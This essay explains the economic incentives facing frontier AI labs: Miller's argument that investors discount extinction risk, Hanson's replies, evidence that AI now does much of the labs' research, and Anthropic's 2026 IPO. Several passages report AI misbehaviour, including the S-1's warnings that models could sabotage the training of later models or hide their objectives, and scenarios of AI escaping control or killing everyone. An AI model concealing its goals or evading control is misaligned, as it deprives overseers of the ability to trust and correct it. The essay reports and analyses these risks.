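# Economic incentives for a firm that might produce a technological singularity: competition, secrecy and the pressure to deploy

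## What kind of firm is this, and why might ordinary business incentives fail?

A technological singularity is a change caused by machines more intelligent than people, and so fast and deep that existing economic and social arrangements may not survive it. No such change has happened, and many researchers doubt that one will. In the best-known account, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design would become a better designer, make the next improvement sooner, and eventually far exceed human intelligence.

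Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An AI that was superb at AI research but mediocre at law or medicine could start Good's loop without being an AGI. Some writers reserve the term recursive self-improvement for cases in which no human takes part. Most of the evidence so far concerns a weaker version, in which people still direct the work.

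The companies that might bring this about are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In most respects they are ordinary businesses. They raise money from investors, sell subscriptions and compete for customers and staff. Economists have good reasons to expect the pursuit of profit to make most businesses behave tolerably well, but those reasons depend on conditions that a frontier lab may not meet. (The economist James Miller noticed a further oddity in 2012: success might make the investors' winnings worthless.)

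### When profit is a good guide

A bakery pays for flour, ovens and its bakers' time at prices that roughly reflect what those things are worth to others, so it makes a profit only if customers value the bread more than the other uses of what went into it. If its bread makes people ill, it loses customers and a court may order it to pay damages, so the owner has a reason to keep the kitchen clean. If a new recipe turns out badly, the bakery is left with a tray of unsold loaves and can bake another batch the next morning.

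An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Smoke from a bakery's chimney is an externality if the neighbours breathe it and the baker pays nothing. Courts and regulators deal with many such harms by making whoever caused them pay.

If a firm's product could irreversibly harm everyone, the firm would still pay for inputs such as chips and electricity, but it could not compensate for the harm. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose only the money they put in. This rarely matters for a bakery, because its assets and insurance can usually cover its worst accident. In the worst case for a frontier lab, no court would be left to award damages, and even a lesser disaster could cause more harm than any company is worth.

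Expected value, the average of the possible results with each weighted by its probability, shows how wide the gap can get. Take some invented numbers. A company worth $1 trillion can release a product that has a 99% chance of adding $500 billion to its value and a 1% chance of doing $500 trillion of damage, its own bankruptcy included. In trillions of dollars:

- for the shareholders: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.485
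- for the world: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.505

The shareholders gain by going ahead, but the world loses. The calculation for the world leaves out what customers and bystanders would gain from the product, and those gains would have to exceed $4.5 trillion to reverse the result. Gains that large are conceivable for a technology that might cure diseases. Externalities can be benefits too, so a lab that captures only a small part of the good it does could, in principle, move too slowly. Both calculations also count only money, although shareholders and managers would suffer personally in a catastrophe.

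An irreversible catastrophe also removes the chance to try again. Expected value is a sensible guide for someone who takes many small gambles, because good and bad luck average out, but later gains cannot offset a loss that rules out further gambles. Small risks add up. A firm that runs a 1% risk of such a catastrophe with each of ten successive models runs a risk of nearly 10% over the series (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A good safety record offers little reassurance, since at that level of risk nine safe releases in a row would happen about 91% of the time.

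This argument applies to the extreme case. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice or loses a customer's files, the firm can pay compensation, apologise and fix the fault, and ordinary incentives work about as well as they do for a bakery.

Competition adds another difficulty. Suppose two bakeries on the same street would both prefer to close on Sundays. If only one opens, it takes the other's customers, some of them permanently. Each therefore opens whatever the other does. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. It does little harm here, since the bakers lose a day off but their customers get fresh bread on Sundays. Two labs that each cut a month of safety testing, for fear that the other will release first, could be stuck in the same way, but much of the risk would fall on people who never bought anything from either.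 Whether real labs face such payoffs is an empirical question.

### The companies in late 2026

A handful of companies fit the description. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of competing models. As of March 2026 these were Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Anthropic, in first place, led OpenAI, in fourth, by 22 points on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, which implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer in about 53 comparisons out of 100. Models change too quickly for the order to mean much by the end of the year, but a lab with rivals this close has reason to think that it could lose the lead after a short delay. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was not in the top tier but also trains large models.

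OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the easiest firms to assess because AI is nearly all they sell. The revenue figures below come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, the losses from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the valuations and capital figures from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

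| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (private funding round, November) | about $2 trillion (first day of share trading, 19 November) |
| Capital raised in 2026 | $122 billion in March; about $11 billion in November, from a round of up to $20 billion | over $107 billion at its November share listing |

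Reports conflict on OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is a recent period's sales projected over a whole year. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put the figure at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected it to $50 billion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) gave roughly the same number. The figures differ because of accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, so it is the better one to compare with Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July. The same difference in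 method widens the gap between the quarterly revenues in the table. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth over the next two months, but this claim rests on a single small outlet.

The other companies are harder to measure. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, so their total revenue is a poor guide to the size of that work. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion early in 2026 and merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round in October, according to Nairametrics.

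OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in during the third quarter. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, but according to Khaleej Times it has committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing capacity, about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Both companies' plans work only if sales keep growing quickly.

### How much AI research AI already does

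Good's loop requires AI that can do AI research, and some of the evidence that it can comes from tests. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper by rerunning its code on its data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. However, reproducing a paper is much easier than having the idea for it, and no public test can show how the pace of work changes inside a company.

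In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs disclose how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic's own index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did not reach level 5 in any area the company measured.

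That is a steep rise, but the figure needs careful interpretation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The company drew the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A lab could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and move no faster if those tasks weren't slowing it down.

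Published estimates of the acceleration in AI R&D rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on tests and risks published with the model) put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. On 5 November it concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and roughly estimates that the use of AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Its estimate was higher than the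 one in the Haiku card partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Several things weaken the finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

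METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. At Google, AI generates about half of the new code. Neither fact measures whether AI development has sped up. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

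### Whether a singularity will happen

People who accept the same figures still draw different conclusions from them. thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it came that soon, it would probably kill everyone. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could intervene.

Sceptics expect bottlenecks to limit how much AI can speed up research. Part of their case is Amdahl's law: the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how fast the whole job can be done. If AI did 90% of a lab's work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the lab would go only ten times faster. The Decoder reports that something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck. Shortages of data or energy could also slow progress. The second *International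 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Investors therefore have to value these companies without knowing whether one will happen.

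## Why would investors fund a project that might make money worthless?

In 2012, Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* that a self-interested investor would ignore a risk of human extinction when deciding whether to buy a company's shares, and that in some cases the risk would make the shares easier to sell. The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

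Miller assumes that a firm's attempt to build an AGI can end in one of three ways:

- Unsuccessful: the firm fails to build an AGI, and its investors are worse off for having backed it.
- Riches: the firm builds an AGI that does extremely profitable work, such as writing software or developing drugs. Society may change a great deal, but money still has value.
- Foom: the AGI improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds ours, and the upheaval destroys the value of money.

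Miller uses the word foom, which he took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for very different outcomes that share only one feature, which is that people who invested beforehand are no better off for having done so. In one, the AGI has killed everybody. In others, nothing is scarce, everyone is so rich that their old savings are trivial, or whoever holds power distributes wealth without regard to who owned what before. Miller also includes a few stranger cases, such as all conscious beings merging into one.

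### Leaving foom out of the sum

Suppose an investor must choose between the firm's shares and a government bond. The shares do better if the firm succeeds, and the bond does better if it fails. After foom both are worthless, so the choice makes no difference. The investor can therefore ignore foom and compare the two only over the outcomes in which money still matters. This is called conditional valuation.

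If a successful firm repays some multiple of the original stake, and a failed one repays nothing, each dollar invested is worth

(chance of riches × multiple) ÷ (chance of riches + chance of failure)

and the investor buys if that beats what other assets would return in the same outcomes. Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. In both of the plans below, success pays tenfold.

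| | Riches | Failure | Foom | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.05 × 10 ÷ 1.00 = 0.5 |
| Plan B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.05 × 10 ÷ 0.10 = 5 |

Investors refuse Plan A because they expect to lose half their money. They fund Plan B, although it is no more likely to succeed, because most of its failures are catastrophes in which investors who bought bonds instead would also lose everything.

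Whether foom helps the firm in this way depends on which outcomes it replaces. In Miller's example, one research path has a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure. The other has a 1% chance of each and a 98% chance of foom. On each path, riches are as likely as failure, so the investor should be equally willing to back either. Miller has in mind a firm that writes thousands of self-improving programs hoping that one will make money, much as a drug company tests thousands of compounds.

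Small investors would also be equally willing to fund a project whether its foom would be good or bad. Miller compares two paths that each carry a 98% chance of failure, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of foom, which would create a utopia on one path and kill everyone on the other. If the lethal path were slightly cheaper, the firm could raise money more easily by taking it.

Traders know a version of this reasoning. *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017) retells a story from 1962, when the Wall Street trader Art Cashin was eighteen. He heard a rumour that Russia had launched its rockets and tried to sell just before the market closed. Another man later told him that he should have been buying, because if the rumour was true, nobody would be alive to settle the trade.

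The rule changes a valuation more when foom is more likely. Leaving out a 1% chance of foom raises the value of a dollar invested by only about 1%, because the investor divides by 0.99 instead of 1. Plan B's startling result depends on a 90% chance of foom. The conclusion that investors are indifferent between utopia and extinction is more robust, because it holds however small the chance of foom is.

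The rule also compares investments only with each other, but people can spend their money instead. Averaged over all the outcomes, with foom counted as zero, a dollar in Plan B is worth 50 cents, and a dollar in a bond that returns the dollar is worth only 10 cents. The shares are the better investment, but a dollar spent today buys a dollar's worth of dinner whatever happens next year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that this choice between saving and spending matters for the whole economy. In standard economic models, people save less if they expect to die soon or to be much richer soon. Either expectation would push up interest rates, but share prices could move either way.

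A high chance of foom should therefore reduce total savings but send a larger share of what remains to firms like the one in Plan B. Miller saw part of this. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's 2012 book, Hanson says Miller suggested that AI development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought everyone would gain or lose equally.

### The asteroid and the mine

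Miller gave a simpler version of the argument in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a 2013 interview with MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that if a huge asteroid might hit the Earth and destroy mankind, you should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if it hits, nobody will be left to collect from you.

He then imagined a founder who cannot raise money because the chance of riches is too low. The founder comes up with what Miller calls an evil alternative, a plan with the same chance of riches under which every failure destroys humanity. The founder can now truthfully tell investors that other companies' shares are very unlikely to do better.

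Luke Muehlhauser, the interviewer, pointed out that the comparison with an asteroid fails because investors can refuse to fund a dangerous company, while refusing to bet on an asteroid would not stop it. This raises the question of why investors would pay for something that might kill them.

Miller answered with a story, borrowing from Tolkien, about a mine that probably contains mithril, an extremely valuable metal. Digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter asks you to invest. If you refuse, somebody else will probably pay, perhaps one of the many people who don't believe in Balrogs. The promoter needs many backers and could manage without you. Even if you stopped this expedition, another would dig eventually, because mithril has military uses and governments will want it. You face the danger whether or not you invest, so you might as well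 own some of the mithril.

On this view, a self-interested investor considers how much their investment would change the chance of mankind's destruction, rather than the overall chance that the company will destroy mankind. Miller thinks that for most investors the change is zero or very close to it.

Miller makes the same assumption in the chapter and justifies it by how stock markets work. If a company's prospects make its shares worth $20 and you buy some, the price may rise slightly, but somebody else will soon sell and push it back to $20. By this standard, even Bill Gates would be a small investor in IBM if he owned $100 million of its stock.

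Miller doubts that people consider their own tiny influence on the singularity, even with billions of years of happiness at stake. Some people believe that a singularity is coming and that donating to a particular charity would make a good one more likely. Most of them, Miller included, still spend money on holidays and video games. This is decent evidence of how people behave, though it doesn't show that they are right to ignore their influence. Miller also notes that investors who did consider it would still leave out the effect on everyone else. They would therefore put too much money into firms that might cause a disaster and too little into firms that might bring about a utopia.

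The argument is most persuasive for someone buying a few shares on an exchange, and less persuasive for a fund that puts several billion dollars into a private round. Anthropic, which sold shares under a prospectus in November 2026, now has shareholders of the first kind.

### When an investor can change the odds

Plan B can be reworked for an investor who matters. Suppose that the plan will certainly go ahead if this investor joins, and that otherwise there is some chance, q, that other people will fund it anyway. The alternative is a bond that returns exactly one dollar. Averaged over all outcomes, with foom counted as zero, a dollar is worth:

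- if the investor joins: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5
- if the investor refuses: q × 0.1 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 0.9q

Joining is better only if q is above about 56%. An investor who is sure that others will step in should therefore join, but one who could stop the plan single-handedly should refuse on financial grounds alone, because the plan threatens the rest of their savings.

This calculation leaves out the value of staying alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person. At that rate, if foom means extinction, Plan B's 90% chance of foom costs each person $9 million. This is a crude figure, since people probably want more per percentage point to accept a large risk than a small one. Using it, q would have to be above about 96% for someone with $1 million to invest.

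The outcome depends almost entirely on what investors believe about each other. If they all expect the plan to be funded without them, they all join, and if they all expect it to fail without them, nobody joins. Either expectation proves correct, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Everybody lives in the second, but no single small investor can move the group there from the first. The promoter of Miller's mine never mentions this. He treats other people's decision to dig as a given, when some of them may be digging only because they expect everyone else to.

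Even an investor who could stop the project would weigh only the risk to their own life. At Jones's rate, a 1% risk of death to 340 million Americans is a loss of $34 trillion, and the investor would bear almost none of it.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose reply was printed after Miller's chapter, thought that large investors might solve this problem. He expected private companies to take on ambitious and risky AI projects more readily than companies listed on a stock exchange, which he thought mostly make investments that poorly informed speculators can feel confident about. Private firms accounted for 54.5% of American business investment in 2007, and a controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of them. Such an owner would consider the outcomes in which money loses its value, because the owner has to live through them and can change what the firm does. Hanson concluded that, to the extent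 that Miller's problem is real, we might prefer private firms to do this research.

This is a fair point, but it has limits. His figures describe American private firms in general, most of which have little in common with an AI lab that needs tens of billions of dollars from outsiders. A controlling owner who believes that a rival will build the same thing anyway is also back in the position of Miller's small investor. And the owner's self-interest still leaves out the rest of the world. (How founders have actually used their control is a question about particular companies.)

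### Why a firm might avoid friendly software

Miller claims that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI, which he defines as a set of programming methods that make it extremely likely that any intelligence explosion will go well for humanity. This is his oddest claim, because one would expect investors to welcome such a framework.

He argues that investors get nothing extra from foom, even a utopian one, because everyone who kept their money in the bank would enjoy the utopia too. A firm that could end only in failure or foom would therefore raise nothing from self-interested investors, who need some chance of getting rich.

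Suppose a firm that builds an AGI can either hold it back and make money or let it improve itself. To attract investors, the firm has to promise to hold the AGI back.

If the firm has used the friendly framework, nobody will believe this promise. Letting the AGI improve itself would create a utopia, which everyone, including the investors, would eventually prefer to a large dividend. Investors can foresee this, so they don't invest. If a self-improving AGI would instead kill everyone, the promise is believable, because the firm would prefer profits to extinction. A firm that wants funding therefore has an incentive to choose a design that makes the friendly framework hard to use. But if that AGI escapes control by accident, a catastrophe is more likely than it would have been with the framework.

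A utopia that nobody can be excluded from is a public good. Like a lighthouse, it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. Each investor would therefore like the friendly firm to succeed but would prefer that somebody else fund it.

The conclusion holds only if the firm can choose between riches and foom after it succeeds, and if investors think that far ahead. Miller allows in a footnote that a firm might still use the framework if it made failure less likely and did not guarantee that a deliberate foom would turn out well. A framework that makes AI systems more reliable could easily reduce the firm's risk of failure, since unreliable products are hard to sell.

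In its review of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), the blog Bayesian Investor doubted that small investors would often know enough about a software project to tell an AGI that rapidly improves itself to superintelligence from one that merely makes some people rich. The company might keep the project quiet or misdescribe it, and investors might not believe an accurate report because it would sound much like reports from projects that had failed.

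That seems right, and it seriously weakens the claim about friendly software, because a firm has no reason to distort its design to reassure investors who don't understand the design. It weakens the argument for conditional valuation less. An investor who has never heard of an intelligence explosion, and asks only how often such a firm would make money compared with how often it would go bankrupt, will put the same price on Plan B as one who has thought carefully about extinction and left it out of the valuation.

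### A book that summons genies

So far the firm has had no rivals. To show what rivals would change, Miller tells a story about a magic book that lets its reader summon a genie. The reader has to choose how powerful the genie will be. A genie that is too weak is useless, and one that is too strong escapes and destroys mankind. Somewhere in between is what Miller calls the slave point, the power level at which the genie is most likely to obey and hand over gold. The reader doesn't know where that point lies. If it is low, genies are naturally strong and easily get out of control, but if it is high, a cautious summoner will get nothing.

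Just before finishing the spell, the reader learns from the book that other people have copies and are summoning genies at the same moment. Miller argues that the reader should then choose a stronger genie. If the ideal level is low, somebody else will probably destroy the world anyway. The reader's caution therefore makes a difference mainly when the ideal level is high and caution isn't needed.

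Some more invented numbers make this easier to follow. Say that the ideal level is equally likely to be low or high, that an obedient genie is worth 1, a useless one 0, and the end of the world −3. A weak genie obeys if the level is low and is useless if it is high. A strong genie destroys the world if the level is low and obeys if it is high. For a lone summoner:

- weak genie: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
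- strong genie: 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −1

The lone summoner chooses the weak genie. Now suppose that when the level is low, there is a 90% chance that somebody else ends the world. That loss is the same whatever the reader does, so it can be left out of the comparison:

- weak genie: 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05
- strong genie: 0.5 × 0.1 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.35

The strong genie is now the better choice, although it is just as dangerous as before. The other summoners reason the same way, so the world is more likely to end if the level is low, which gives everyone another reason to choose a strong genie.

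The effect depends on how closely the firms' disasters are linked. If either every AGI would go foom or none would, a firm has no reason to change its plans because of its rivals' disasters, since theirs happen only when its own does. Miller's result holds only if the link is looser, so that some firms' AGIs may go foom while others' do not.

Miller concludes that competition for profit could either increase or reduce the risks people take. Gold is worth less when several people have obedient genies, so success is less worth dying for. But a reader is most likely to be the only winner if genies are hard to summon, which favours a strong genie. Competition between two rival armies makes both take more risk, because each would suffer badly if only the other had an obedient genie.

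Miller expected powerful countries to avoid regulating AI research because regulation would harm their economies and militaries, and he thought small groups could work in secret even if governments agreed on limits. He put more hope in the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that might make safe designs cheaper to use. The charity later changed its name to MIRI, and its interview lists Miller as one of its research advisors.

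### How sudden would it have to be?

Hanson accepted Miller's logic and agreed that share prices reflect a firm's expected returns only in cases where money still has value, while people care about what happens in every case. But he called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one public company building an entire AGI in a single project, and succeeding so quickly that nobody else had time to react.

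When MIRI asked him to clarify, Hanson said he would instead assume a whole industry in which each firm makes a small part of the total product, competes with several others making the same part, and improves that part slightly with each innovation. No single company in such an industry could suddenly transform the world.

Part of the disagreement is about how much one machine could do alone. In a passage that Hanson quotes in his review, Miller explains Hanson's scepticism using James Bond villains who develop terrible new weapons on a private island with a handful of henchmen. In reality, a small team, even one led by a genius, would not out-innovate all the world's arms manufacturers. An AI only slightly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would have the same difficulty, because to cause an intelligence explosion it would have to outpace the rest of humanity by an enormous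 margin.

Miller replied in the interview that an AI made of easily altered code, unlike a villain on an island, could run Good's loop on itself, testing each change before keeping it. He thought there was a significant chance that an AGI would go from human-level intelligence to something vastly greater within days. But he conceded that his analysis becomes worthless if an intelligence explosion is unlikely enough, and that the history of technology supports Hanson's view, because such an explosion would be a sharp break with everything before it.

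The evidence from 2026 fits neither picture perfectly. Several labs are close together, and even the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is far from remaking the world in a few days. This is closer to what Hanson expected. But a few companies train whole models, and each is trying to make a system that can do almost everything, whereas Hanson expected many specialists who would each add a small component.

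Much of Miller's argument would survive a slower change. Conditional valuation requires that money eventually becomes worthless, which could take years. A crowded industry strengthens the story of the mine, because it is easier to believe that somebody else will dig. A slower change would also give investors time to sell their shares and spend the proceeds, and governments time to act after the first serious accident, though they might do nothing.

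### Would money really lose its value?

The other large assumption is that investments made before a singularity will be worth nothing after it. Many people disagree, and some think wealth will matter more. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes that case.

As long as many parties trade with each other, they will need some way to decide who gets what, and that usually means prices. Abundance doesn't remove this need, because even an enormous amount of stuff is finite. An economy planned entirely by one AI might do without prices.

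Money might also buy more than it does now. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and it had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Brilliant people are rare and hard to identify, and many of them care about something other than pay. If AI could do their work, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best researcher as they liked. People without money would lose their main source of bargaining power, their labour.

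The essay argues that governments probably wouldn't reduce the resulting inequality. It cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy. The essay allows for exceptions, including a new political movement that AI somehow helps. It also acknowledges that humanity might go extinct, in which case investments wouldn't matter.

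If this is right, some of the worlds that Miller put under foom belong under riches. Suppose that a third of Plan B's 90% is a transformed world in which shareholders still get their tenfold return. The chance of riches rises to 35%, and a dollar invested is worth 0.35 × 10 ÷ 0.40 = 8.75. Investors would be even keener to fund the plan, and they would still ignore the 60% chance of a foom that pays nobody.

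But investors would no longer be indifferent to how a singularity turns out. They would prefer firms that made them more likely to survive and keep their property. This undermines Miller's claim that investors don't care whether they are funding a utopia or an extermination, which holds only if both pay them nothing. Their preferences would still be a poor match for everyone else's. For example, a purely self-interested shareholder would count it as a loss if AI cured every disease and divided all wealth equally.

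Others doubt that investors could keep what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that people could live off the profits of an AI economy while contributing almost nothing, but does not expect this to happen by default where AIs compete, even if humans own all the capital at the start. *Keeping capital is the challenge* agrees that capital will probably matter more, but warns that existing holdings will keep their value only if reliable information remains available. A share is a claim that a court or registrar has to recognise, and it is hard to know whether they would still do so after a singularity.

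Investors may fund the project if they see even a modest chance that wealth will decide their position after a singularity. Maresca (2025) models households that expect transformative AI and finds that they accept lower returns on productive capital, because owning wealth before the change has a strategic value of its own.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a singularity that makes the economy as a whole richer but reduces the typical household's income. In the model, AI shares rise in value just when the household is struggling, so people will pay extra for them as insurance. With a 1% chance of a singularity in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

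The result calls for caution because Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. In the preface he points out errors, including a proposition about blocking AI development that is wrong as written. But the insurance effect is simple to check. In the paper's main example, the household's spending falls by a quarter, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable in the model.

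Extinction lowers the price of AI shares relative to other shares in Chen's model, whereas in Plan B it raised the value of the firm. The two results are consistent because extinction replaces outcomes where the firm goes bankrupt in Plan B, but outcomes where AI shares pay out well in Chen's model. Someone who fears losing their job to AI can therefore have a sensible reason to buy shares in AI companies, but has less reason to if they expect AI to kill them instead.

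## What do investors and markets show that they believe?

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company selling little besides frontier AI whose shares the public could buy. Three weeks earlier, it had warned the public that such technology could threaten humanity. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The sale is a good place to look for evidence on Miller's claim that investors leave extinction out of their calculations, although the buyers' reasons are much harder to observe than the price they paid.

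Anthropic, which Khaleej Times called the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company, is the first whose main business is AI. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, went public many years ago, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, did so in June 2026. Their share prices are worse evidence of what investors think about AI, because they also depend on advertising, rockets and satellites.

### The first day of trading

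Anthropic had first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.75 trillion including those promised to employees and others. The often-quoted figure of $2 trillion is based on the opening price, so the company's value on paper fell by about a quarter of a trillion dollars within a few hours. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that both main US indexes also fell that day, by more than 2%.

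Some investors bought shares for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Index funds must hold whatever is in the index they follow, and one research firm quoted by Khaleej Times expected them to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. An analyst at another firm thought some investors simply didn't want to miss a rare opportunity. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Several of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so they gain from its spending even if its shares do badly.

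The public offering also included only about 7.5% of the company's shares. When so few shares trade, a small group of enthusiasts can set the price for the whole company. Existing shareholders will be free to sell theirs in stages. The National quotes an analyst who says the first year will test the price. The analyst works at PitchBook, a research firm that had valued the shares at $79.

Even taken at face value, the price could make sense to investors who don't expect a singularity. It values Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a mature company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn about $88 billion a year to justify that value. If those profits were ten years away and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, it would need to earn about $227 billion a year. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024. An investor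 could pay $97 a share because they expect Anthropic to become one of the most profitable companies in history, even if they expect the world to stay much the same otherwise.

### What Anthropic told its investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus that lists the risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Some reports give 80 pages, which TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) took from an early draft that Reuters saw in September. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

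Anthropic's most quoted warning is that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse the systems, copy them, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledges this concern among its own staff.

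Other passages describe safety risks. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they misbehaved while doing this work, they could introduce faults into the training of later models. Some models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to tell whether they are safe. Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures.

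Anthropic also admits that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. So insurance might do little to make up for the company's own inability to pay.

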